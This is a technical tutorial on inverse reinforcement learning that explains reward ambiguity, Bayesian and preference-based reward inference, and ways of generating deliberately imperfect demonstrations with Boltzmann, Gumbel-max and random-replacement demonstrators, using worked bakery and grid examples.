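# Deliberately Imperfect Demonstrations for Inferring Reward Functions

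## What a demonstration tells about a reward, and what it leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each step of a task, with higher numbers for better steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies this function and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The behaviour used in IRL is usually a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, and most methods assume that the demonstrator was good at the task. Some researchers instead make demonstrations flawed on purpose, by adding random errors, staging failures or writing worse answers. They do this because flawless behaviour often fits many rewards, and a mistake of a known kind can help to tell those rewards apart.

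Inferring a reward, rather than copying the behaviour, can help a robot handle situations the expert never demonstrated. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. With behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, the robot turns right where the expert turned right and can fail at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route.

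### A walk to the bakery

Suppose somebody wants bread from a bakery. The task has four states: at home, on the street, in the park, and at the bakery. At home, they can leave by the street, leave through the park, or stay in. Getting bread earns 10 points, and each minute of walking subtracts 1. The street route takes five minutes (two to the street state and three more to the bakery), and the park route takes eight (four to the park state and four more to the bakery).

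A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; "always take the street" is a policy. The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, which is 10 − 5 = 5 by the street, 10 − 8 = 2 through the park, and 0 for staying in. In longer tasks, researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. γ can be 1 for a walk this short.

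The Q-value of an action, written Q*, is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Entering the park loses 4 points for the first half of the route, and the best return from there is 10 − 4 = 6, so the Q-value of entering the park from home is −4 + 6 = 2. In general, an action's Q-value is the reward of the step plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the states the step may lead to. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so here it takes the street every Saturday.

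Now suppose an observer knows the map and how many points walking takes away, but not how many points bread is worth. The observer sees a walker who never makes mistakes take the street on 52 Saturdays. The observer can conclude that bread is worth at least 5 points to this person, since otherwise staying in would have been better, but a value of 5.01 fits the record as well as 500 does.

### Why the best behaviour fits many rewards

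The gap shows as soon as conditions change. Compare the original reward with one in which bread is worth 6:

| Plan from home | Return if bread is worth 10 | Return if bread is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 5 | 1 |
| Park | 2 | −2 |
| Stay in | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the street highest, so both produce identical demonstrations. If the street is closed for roadworks, the walker who values bread at 10 goes through the park, while the walker who values it at 6 stays at home. A robot that inferred the wrong reward would do the wrong thing on the first morning of the roadworks, and another 52 Saturdays of perfect demonstrations would not have shown it which reward was right.

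Many different reward functions make the observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. More data of the same kind does not remove this ambiguity, because the reward stays unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021).

The most problematic reward in the set is the one that gives zero for everything. Every plan then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including "always take the street". Any other constant reward has the same effect if all plans run for the same number of steps, or forever, as the standard theory assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses linear constraints to describe the feasible reward set, meaning all reward functions consistent with the demonstrations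 and with the assumptions about their quality. The paper points out that a uniform reward satisfies all of these constraints, so a solver that checks nothing else may output one.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate the ambiguities that matter from those that don't. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, doesn't change behaviour in any environment, so fixing a scale loses nothing. They also set aside the constant reward, because no experiment can exclude it. The remaining ambiguity is the bakery problem, in which two rewards produce the same behaviour in the observed environment but can produce different behaviour in another. In their example, an agent on a grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y on the way is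 also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps.

Their remedy is to move the walls and observe again. In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, one square had a reward of 10, five squares had 1 and the rest had 0. The best of the many single-grid set-ups they tried still had a worst-square error above 5, half the scale, and redesigning the maze between observations reduced the error. Deliberately imperfect demonstrations are an alternative when nobody can rebuild the environment. The map stays the same but the behaviour varies, so the walker sometimes ends up in the park or at home. How often each happens can carry information about the rewards that the street alone doesn't reveal.

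How much of the ambiguity must be removed depends on what the reward will be used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test. If f(R) is the data that a reward R would generate, and g(R) is what one wants to compute from R, such as an optimal policy, then the data suffice if any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. The 6-point and 10-point rewards pass this test for next Saturday's walk on an open street but fail it for the week of the roadworks.

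Some ambiguity passes this test everywhere. If the walker gains 3 extra points on reaching the street and loses 3 on leaving it, every trip from home has the same return as before. This is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so a learner that only needs a good policy can ignore this ambiguity.

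### Behaviour as evidence: likelihood, prior and Bayes' rule

If many rewards fit, one can keep them all and weigh them. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this in 2007. Their method needs a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed behaviour D if the reward were R, and a prior, which is the probability of R before anyone has seen the behaviour. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

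P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

Suppose the walker's reward is one of three candidates, bread worth 10, bread worth 6, or zero for everything, each with a prior probability of one third. Assume also that the walker always picks a best action and chooses at random among equals. Three trips by the street have a likelihood of 1 under either bread reward and (1/3)³ = 1/27 under the zero reward, which makes all three actions equal. The posterior is 27/55, or 49%, for each bread reward and under 2% for the zero reward. The zero reward becomes this unlikely only because of the assumption about how people break ties. The two bread rewards remain equally likely, and more trips by a flawless walker would not change that, so any preference between them in the final answer must come from the prior.

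So the choice of prior matters. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states should have rewards near zero, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends when a few goal states matter and the others do not. They also show that Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which returned a single reward, is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior when the expert is optimal and the full policy is available. Finally, they prove that if one policy must be chosen for a whole distribution of rewards, the policy that is optimal for the average reward under the posterior minimises the expected loss.

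The likelihood can allow for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir use what researchers now call a Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q*), so better actions are more likely but bad ones remain possible. They also assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise reward and follows a fixed policy, which lets them multiply the probabilities of single choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if two rewards have the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no method that relies on such policies can tell them apart, even with unlimited data. For example, potential shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the choice probabilities do not change.

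### Comparisons as evidence: the Bradley-Terry loss

The other route to a reward goes through preference pairs, meaning two trajectories or answers with a label for the better one. Zermelo introduced the standard model for such data in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It gives each item a score and lets the difference in scores determine the odds:

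P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this to behaviour by letting r be the sum of predicted rewards over a short clip. They compare it to chess ratings, where a gap in Elo points predicts who wins. To train a reward model, one adjusts its parameters to make the recorded labels probable, which means minimising

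loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

averaged over all pairs. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward models that learn from pairwise preferences. It too is a likelihood, of labels instead of actions, and in practice it usually comes without an explicit prior over rewards.

On the walk to the bakery, with bread worth 10, the street trip scores 5 and the park trip 2. The model gives a probability of σ(3) = 0.953 that a judge prefers the street, and a label recording that preference has a loss of 0.049 (natural logarithm). With bread worth 6, the scores are 1 and −2, so the difference and the loss are the same. This comparison can't help estimate the value of bread, because both trips end with bread. Suppose the judge instead compares the park trip with staying in, which scores 0, and prefers the park. This label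 has a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13 under the 10-point reward, but a probability of 0.12 and a loss of 2.13 under the 6-point reward. One comparison between two inferior plans can therefore help distinguish the two rewards, which a year of optimal Saturday trips could not do, provided that the data include the inferior plans and somebody labels them sensibly.

Since only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score does not change the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It concludes that a reward model should be judged by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, and that the raw score should not be read as an absolute measure. Doubling all the returns on the walk leaves the optimal policy unchanged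 but raises the predicted preference for the street from 0.953 to 0.998, so comparisons with realistic disagreement among judges give some information about the strength of preferences as well as their order.

The formula has known defects. It predicts almost no errors when the gap between two items is large, but tired or inattentive people err at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which would lower the 0.953 to 0.907. The formula also puts all items in one ranking, so it cannot represent circular preferences, such as Fang and colleagues' example of Rock-Paper-Scissors. And because it scores each item alone, it can miss information that comparing the two directly would provide. The robot reward model in *Robometer* (2026) processes both videos together and predicts the label directly. On unfamiliar test data, its ranking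 of trajectories reached a Kendall's τ of 0.655 (1 is a perfect ordering), against 0.325 for a Bradley-Terry version.

### Found and manufactured imperfection

Most imperfections in demonstrations are unintended. Kim and colleagues name limited skill, scarce resources and corrupted data as causes, and mention robot operators of uneven proficiency and the human raters whose work trains language models. The researcher has to guess how bad each demonstrator is and in what way, and everything inferred about the reward depends on that guess.

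*Manufactured* imperfection comes from a procedure the researcher chose. For example, a program might sample actions from known Q-values, replace a fixed share of a policy's actions with random ones, drop an object halfway through a grasp, or ask a language model for a worse answer. The researcher often knows the size of the flaw and can sometimes label the demonstration without asking a judge. However, these flaws may not resemble the ones that people or robots produce unprompted.

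Researchers produce deliberately imperfect demonstrations for several reasons. One is to shrink the set of feasible rewards by recording behaviour that is more likely under some rewards than others. Another is to provide the worse examples that a comparison loss requires and that a collection of expert demonstrations lacks. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) illustrates how reward learning and imitation differ in their use of failures, whether deliberate or not. Its method trains a reward on pairs of positive and negative trajectories with the Bradley-Terry loss, but keeps the negative ones out of the model that imitates behaviour because they would corrupt it. Without negative demonstrations, the method uses ordinary IRL on the positive ones.

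The remaining use of deliberately imperfect demonstrations is to test inference methods. Nobody can measure how far an inferred reward lies from a human's true reward, so Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with more true reward. Ramachandran and Amir similarly used synthetic demonstrators with built-in flaws. They generated random decision problems of 10 to 1,000 states, drew the rewards themselves, and built two kinds of agent: one that learned by trial and error but stopped shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. From both agents' trajectories, the Bayesian method recovered rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The short-sighted agent makes this a harder test than it looks, because its mistakes are systematic and the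 method's likelihood assumes random mistakes.

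## Producing demonstrations by sampling from Q-values

A common way to produce imperfect demonstrations is to simulate a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The researcher fixes a reward, computes its Q-values, and samples actions at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. The true reward is therefore known, and a single parameter, β, controls how many mistakes the demonstrations contain. The demonstrations also fit many inference methods, since Boltzmann rationality is one of the most common behavioural models in IRL, according to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024).

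### From a known reward to Q-values

In a small task with known rules, value iteration computes Q*. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly updates every action in every state, using the values from the previous sweep:

Q(s, a) ← reward of the step + γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

In the bakery example, with bread worth 10 and γ = 1, the first sweep gives −2 for leaving by the street, −4 for leaving through the park and 0 for staying in, because the street and park states still have a value of zero. It also gives 7 for walking on from the street and 6 for walking on from the park. The second sweep adds these values to the choices at the front door, giving −2 + 7 = 5 for the street and −4 + 6 = 2 for the park. A third sweep changes nothing, so these are the Q-values. In tasks that never end, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ,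 and the program stops when the changes become negligible.

Value iteration needs a table with an entry for every state, which is impractical when the state is a camera image. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state and outputs one Q-value per action. Training adjusts the network to make the two sides of the update match on the steps an agent has experienced.

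Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used both approaches. They drew random rewards for 100 grids of 8 × 8 squares and solved each grid by value iteration. For Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and Highway, a driving simulation, they trained a deep Q-network that predicts the distribution of returns as well as their average. For the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders, they used pre-trained, near-optimal networks.

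### From Q-values to a recorded trajectory

A softmax turns the Q-values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(β × Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q*(s, b))

Suppose a state has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. At β = 1, the exponentials exp(βQ) are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values. An action whose Q-value is one point higher than another's is exp(β) times as likely to be chosen, which is 2.7 times at β = 1 and 148 times at β = 5.

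| β | Best action (Q = 2) | Middle action (Q = 1) | Worst action (Q = 0) | 20 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 0.87 |

The last column assumes that all 20 states offer the same three Q-values. At β = 3, the demonstrator errs on only 5% of steps, but nearly two thirds of its trajectories contain at least one mistake. Each choice reduces the expected return by the difference between the best Q-value and the chosen one. Without discounting, the total expected loss is the expected sum of these differences, which over 20 steps is 8.5 points at β = 1 and 0.14 points at β = 5.

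To record a demonstration, the program draws a start state, samples an action, saves the state and action, lets the environment produce the next state, and repeats until the task ends or a step limit is reached. In Bajgar and colleagues' grids, the environment replaced the intended action with a random one 10% of the time. In such a task, the record should contain the intended action, because the likelihood describes the demonstrator's choices, not the environment's randomness. The researchers recorded five trajectories of at most five steps per grid at β = 2, covering at most 25 of the 64 squares. For Lunar Lander (β = 3) and Highway (β = 5), they recorded 1,000 trajectories each and kept 200 of them for evaluation and testing.

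Exponentiating scaled Q-values directly can cause numerical overflow. An expert's return on Lunar Lander is about 270, and with a Q-value that large, β = 3 would require computing exp(810), which is too big for double-precision numbers. Subtracting the state's largest Q-value from all the Q-values in that state before exponentiating prevents the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The formula is also conceptually odd because Q* assumes optimal choices after the current one, but this demonstrator will keep making mistakes. Suppose the state with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0 is one step ahead and every action there ends the task. Under Q*, reaching that state is worth 2, but a demonstrator with β = 1 will collect only 1.58 there on average. The demonstrator can therefore choose a path along a cliff without accounting for the chance that it will slip later.

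Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-consistent alternative whose Q-values account for the demonstrator's own future errors. More than one policy can satisfy that definition, though they noticed no problems from this in practice. *Deep PQR* (2020) instead records 50,000 steps of a policy based on soft Q-values, which include a bonus for randomness. Neither method produces data that follow the softmax of Q*, although the formulas look alike.

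### The same choices from Gumbel noise

A program can sample actions from exactly the same distribution without computing any probabilities. It adds independent noise to each action's β × Q* and takes the action with the highest total. The noise must follow the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The program can generate each noise value by computing −log(−log U), where U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1.

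To see why this works, write w_a for exp(β × Q*(s, a)) and W for the sum of these weights over all actions. The noisy score of action a has the density w_a e^(−x) exp(−w_a e^(−x)) at x. Another action b scores below x with probability exp(−w_b e^(−x)). Action a wins with score x if every other action scores below x, so one multiplies these terms and adds up over all x:

P(a wins) = ∫ w_a e^(−x) exp(−W e^(−x)) dx

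Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of w_a exp(−W t) from t = 0 to infinity, which equals the softmax probability w_a / W.

*A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains the result using visitors to a scientific poster. If 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour on average, independently of each other, the first visitor is a student with probability 8/10. Similarly, the three actions above have arrival rates of 7.39, 2.72 and 1 at β = 1, so the best action arrives first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665. Taking the negative logarithm of the arrival times turns them into Gumbel scores, and the earliest arrival gets the highest score.

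The trick needs only one pass through the actions and no normalising sum (*The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, 2024). It also shows how β sets the size of the demonstrator's errors. Adding Gumbel noise to β × Q* leads to the same choice as adding that noise divided by β to Q*, and standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28. A demonstrator with β = 1 therefore behaves like somebody who misjudges the value of each action by about 1.28 points and then picks the one that seems best. At β = 5, the misjudgement is about 0.26 points. Normally distributed errors would give no closed formula for the choice probabilities, which would make the likelihood harder to compute.

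The program must draw new noise at every step. If it draws noise once per state and reuses it, the demonstrator repeats its mistakes each time it returns to a state, so multiplying the probabilities of individual choices no longer gives the probability of the data.

### β means nothing without a reward scale

Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value. This has the same effect as doubling β, because β and Q* appear in the formula only as a product. With β = 1, the walker who values bread at 10 takes the street with probability 0.947. If the researcher instead counts 20 points for bread and 2 per minute of walking, the probability rises to 0.997, although the walker's preferences are the same.

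A demonstrator with β = 5 in Highway is not necessarily more careful than one with β = 3 in Lunar Lander, because the two tasks have different reward scales. In Lunar Lander, a safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100, whereas an entire Highway episode yields at most 30, so a single point matters much more in Highway.

Discounting further complicates the comparison because a demonstrator with a fixed β wastes steps more often far from the goal than near it. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10, γ is 0.9, and a wasted step only delays the reward. Next to the goal, wasting a step lowers the Q-value by 1, so at β = 5 the odds against wasting it are 148 to 1. Twenty steps earlier, wasting a step lowers the Q-value by only 0.12, and the odds against it are 1.8 to 1.

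Researchers can fix the scale by normalising the reward, but a β chosen under one normalisation does not carry over to another. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) makes the absolute values of the reward's weights add up to 1. Kim and colleagues instead use non-negative rewards that add up to 1 over all pairs of states and actions, so the average reward in their 20 × 20 grid with five actions is only 1/2,000.

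Once the scale is fixed, one can calculate β from an acceptable error rate. For two actions whose Q-values differ by g, an error rate of p requires β = ln((1 − p)/p) / g. An error rate of 5% needs a β of 2.9 if the difference is 1, and 29 if it is 0.1. Reported values of β vary accordingly, and Brown and Niekum mention earlier work that used between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

The notation is also easy to misread. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the Q-values by a temperature η, which is 1/β. *Showing versus Doing* (2026) also divides, by a parameter λ, but calls it an inverse temperature, while *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* multiplies by β and calls it a temperature. Choices become random as β approaches zero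 but optimal as a temperature does, so it helps to check this limit before copying a value.

The inference method also needs a value of β. Bajgar and colleagues normally used the value that had produced the demonstrations, but they also tested mismatches. They chose four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal in gridworlds, and for each demonstrator they trained their method once with each value. With little data, the method predicted the best action most accurately when β was set below its true value. With more data, a correct β mattered more, and a slight underestimate still did less harm than an overestimate.

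Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, explain that assuming too low a β makes rewards that fit the data poorly look plausible. If the assumed β is too high, even similar rewards have very different likelihoods, and the search can get stuck on a bad one. They chose β = 50 for small grid tasks in which the reward depends on earlier events, such as picking up coffee and then delivering it.

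They also made their expert noisy on purpose. An agent trained on the inferred reward outperformed the expert in both coffee tasks (0.68 against 0.55, and 2.0 against 1.37) and matched it in a third task. The noise affected the expert's choices but not its reward, so optimising a well-inferred reward did not require copying the expert's mistakes.

### When a network supplies the Q-values

Sampling requires more accurate Q-values than playing well does. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action only needs the best action to have the highest value in each state, but softmax probabilities also depend on the differences between values. Suppose a network has learned the walk to the bakery correctly, except that it values leaving through the park at 4 instead of 2. The agent still takes the street every Saturday, so measuring its return would not reveal the error. But when sampling at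 β = 1, the error raises the probability of leaving through the park from 4.7% to 27%.

What such data teach about the reward follows from a fact that Bajgar and colleagues use in their inference method. In a discounted task, every reward function has exactly one optimal Q-function and every Q-function belongs to exactly one reward, which one can compute directly:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average over next states s′ of the highest Q(s′, a′))

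For the faulty network, this formula gives a reward of 4 − 6 = −2 for walking to the park, but the researcher had specified −4. The demonstrations are therefore Boltzmann-rational for the wrong reward. A researcher who scores an inference method against −4 would blame the method for an error in the data. To catch the error before sampling, the researcher can use the same formula to compute the reward that the network implies, including for actions it rarely takes, and compare it with the reward used in training.

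The errors tend to be largest in the states the agent has visited least. During training, an agent that mostly takes the actions it rates highest collects few steps through the park, so it has little data to correct its estimate there. The softmax then sends the demonstrator to these states more often than training did, and one mistake can lead to states that were even rarer in training.

Training can also push the estimates upwards, because the update takes the highest of several uncertain values, which favours those that are too high by chance. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher estimate exceeds the truth by 0.56 on average. These errors do not average out over many trajectories as fresh Gumbel noise does, because a trained network gives the same wrong value on every visit.

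Bajgar and colleagues sampled demonstrations for Lunar Lander and Highway only after the Q-function had converged. This sensibly avoids using values that are still changing, but it does not guarantee correct differences between Q-values in states the agent hardly visited. The reward can also change unnoticed, as in their Atari experiments, which follow the standard practice of training on only the sign of each change in the score. A gain of 5 points therefore counts the same as a gain of 30, and demonstrations sampled from the trained network reflect a preference for scoring often, not necessarily for the highest score.

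With continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the sum in the softmax becomes an integral over all possible actions, which usually has no simple solution. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) approximate the integral in the likelihood using a discrete set of sampled actions, and a demonstrator can do the same. They found that this works for actions with few dimensions but expect that actions with many dimensions will need a more sophisticated method. With ten settings per joint, a robot arm with seven joints has ten million combinations. The Gumbel method also extends to continuous spaces, as *A\* Sampling* (2014) shows, but this requires a random process over the whole space and a way to find its maximum.

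The choice of grid also affects the error rate, because the softmax counts every listed action separately. If the worst of the three actions above appears as ten nearly identical variants, each with a Q-value of 0, the probability of the best action at β = 1 falls from 0.665 to 0.367. The demonstrator then looks much less competent, even though the task and β are the same. An evenly spaced grid avoids favouring one region by accident, but the demonstrator will still often choose bad actions if they fill a large region.

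### Random replacement and partly trained agents

A simpler demonstrator follows the optimal policy but replaces each action, with probability ε, by one drawn uniformly at random. It needs only the best action in each state, so wrong differences between Q-values do no harm, and the reward scale does not matter. The price is that all mistakes are equally likely, however costly they are. With three actions, ε = 0.2 gives the best action a probability of 0.867, the same as β = 2 in the example, but the mistakes are distributed differently:

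| Demonstrator | Middle action (Q = 1) | Worst action (Q = 0) | Worst action if its Q-value were −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, β = 2 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.00000000003 |
| Random replacement, ε = 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

If the worst action is driving off a cliff, the softmax demonstrator almost never takes it. The random-replacement demonstrator takes it at least once in 75% of 20-step trajectories, assuming the task continues after the fall. Random replacement is therefore a poor model of people who are careful when the stakes are high, but a reasonable model of a faulty control stick. It also makes it easy to produce trajectories at several noise levels for a ranking method to compare.

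A softmax likelihood can tolerate this kind of noise if the assumed β is low enough. Brown and Niekum generated demonstrations in 9 × 9 grids with an 80% chance of an optimal action and a 20% chance of a random one. They inferred rewards with several values of β and used those rewards to calculate an upper bound on how much return a learned policy loses. For β above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than a simple worst-case bound. At β = 50, they often underestimated the true loss, because the method treated the random actions as nearly optimal and fitted the reward to them. With β that high, an action that is worse by 0.1 points is 148 times less likely than the best one, so a few random errors can outweigh many optimal actions.

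Partly trained agents make more coherent mistakes, which can be very different from random errors. To collect them, the researcher saves copies of an agent during training and records trajectories from the early, weaker ones. Ramachandran and Amir's almost fully trained learner is a mild case. In the bakery example, after one sweep of value iteration, the Q-values at home are −2 for the street, −4 for the park and 0 for staying in. An agent that acts on these values stays at home every Saturday, because the value of bread has not yet propagated back to the home state. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational walker would conclude that bread is worth little.

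When value iteration starts from zero, its values after k sweeps are the best returns obtainable within k steps, so a demonstrator using these early values plans only k steps ahead. Ignorance can cause equally persistent mistakes. Kim and colleagues' demonstrators, for example, don't know about some portals, so they take the best route on a map that leaves those portals out. A half-trained neural network's mistakes are harder to describe because they depend on its random starting weights and its earliest training experience.

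Training time is also an unreliable measure of skill, because performance can drop between one saved copy and the next. Measuring each copy's return under the known reward is safer. These returns show which trajectories are better and by how much, which is enough to produce preference pairs. A method that needs a likelihood is harder to supply with suitable demonstrations, because there is no simple formula for how the agent's mistakes would change under a different reward.

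## How Boltzmann, maximum-entropy and energy-based policies differ

Researchers often describe a demonstrator as choosing actions with probability proportional to exp(β × Q), but some use the optimal Q-value from the previous section and others use a soft Q-value, which includes a bonus for keeping future choices random. A related model applies the exponential to the return of a whole trajectory. With the same reward and the same β, these demonstrators can behave very differently, so a reader cannot tell from the word "Boltzmann" alone how a paper's demonstrations were generated. The term "energy-based" adds to the confusion because it describes how a program represents a policy, not how the demonstrator behaves.

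### Three formulas

The Boltzmann-rational policy is the softmax of Q* from the previous section. Q* assumes that all later choices will be optimal, so it values each state by its best action:

V*(s) = highest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V*(s′) over next states)

The maximum-entropy policy is also a softmax, but its Q-values replace the maximum with the logarithm of a sum:

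V_soft(s) = (1/β) × log Σ_a exp(β × Q_soft(s, a))

Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average of V_soft(s′) over next states)

π(a | s) = exp(β × Q_soft(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β × Q_soft(s, b))

The first two of these lines form the soft Bellman equation. Repeated updates can solve it, as value iteration finds Q*. The resulting policy maximises the expected return plus 1/β times the entropy of its choice in every state it visits. Entropy, −Σ π log π, measures how random a choice is. It is 0 if one action is certain and ln n if n actions are equally likely, so a state with three equally good actions is worth ln(3)/β more than a state with only one of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) points out that a softmax of ordinary Q-values only randomises the current action, whereas a maximum-entropy policy also steers towards states where it can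 randomise later.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole trajectories instead:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β × return) × (product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". In a deterministic environment, the product is 1 for every possible trajectory, so it drops out. The original formula has no β because multiplying all reward weights by β has the same effect.

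Ziebart and colleagues arrived at this model through IRL. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of highway and number of left turns. Many distributions over routes reproduce the demonstrators' average feature counts, so the researchers chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those needed to match the counts. For deterministic environments, that distribution has the exponential form above. To learn the weights, a program compares the demonstrators' feature counts with those the model predicts. If the demonstrators drive more highway miles than the model predicts, the program raises the weight on highway miles.

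### A fork with equal rewards

Suppose β is 1 and a demonstrator has two actions. One ends the task with a reward of 1. The other gives no immediate reward or penalty and leads to a fork with three exits, each with a reward of 1.

Under the Boltzmann-rational policy, both actions have a Q-value of 1, so each has a probability of 50%. Under the maximum-entropy policy, the fork has a soft value of log(3e) = 1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.10. The two actions have weights e and 3e, so the demonstrator ends the task at once 25% of the time and goes to the fork 75% of the time. Weighting trajectories gives the same answer more directly, because all four trajectories have the same return and so each has a probability of 25%.

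Raising β does not remove this difference. The entropy bonus at the fork is ln(3)/β, which shrinks as β grows, but the softmax multiplies it by β, so the two factors cancel and the split stays at 25/75. At β = 1, if the exits are worth only 0.5 each, the Boltzmann-rational policy goes to the fork 38% of the time and the maximum-entropy policy 65%. In this case, the maximum-entropy policy favours the better action only when β exceeds 2 × ln 3, or about 2.2.

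The same thing happens on a street grid. If the destination is one block east and three blocks north, there are four shortest routes, only one of which starts east. At high β, a Boltzmann-rational walker is equally likely to take either street at each corner where both lie on a shortest route. The walker therefore takes the route that starts east 50% of the time, and the others 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. A maximum-entropy walker with a high β takes each route 25% of the time. On the way back, the Boltzmann-rational walker takes the 50% route in reverse only 12.5% of the time, because the corners come in the opposite order.

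Ziebart and colleagues considered this a defect of the Boltzmann-rational model and compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On 7,403 test trips, the trajectory model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. The average log probability of the drivers' routes was −6.85 against −7.91, which makes a typical route almost three times as likely under the trajectory model. Part of this difference in probability may be an artefact, because they limited the trajectory model to a class of reasonably good routes, and having fewer routes gives each one a higher probability. The gain in matched distance is small but does not depend on this artefact.

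Counting routes also affects how long demonstrations last. On a large open grid where each of the four possible moves has a reward of −1, the number of routes roughly quadruples with every extra step, while each route's weight falls by a factor of only 2.72 at β = 1. Long detours then together outweigh direct routes, and without discounting or a step limit the sum over all routes is infinite. Ziebart and colleagues warn that this can happen even when every reward is negative. With a step limit, the recorded walker would wander for most of the time allowed. Preventing this in the grid example requires β above ln 4, or about 1.39. The Boltzmann-rational walker avoids the problem even at β = 1, because it is 7.4 times as likely to step towards the goal as away from it.

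### A gamble with equal averages

Now suppose the demonstrator can take a sure reward of 1 or flip a fair coin for 2 or 0. The coin flip is also worth 1 on average, and no choices follow either action. Q* and the soft Q-value are therefore 1 for both actions, so the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy policies each flip the coin 50% of the time.

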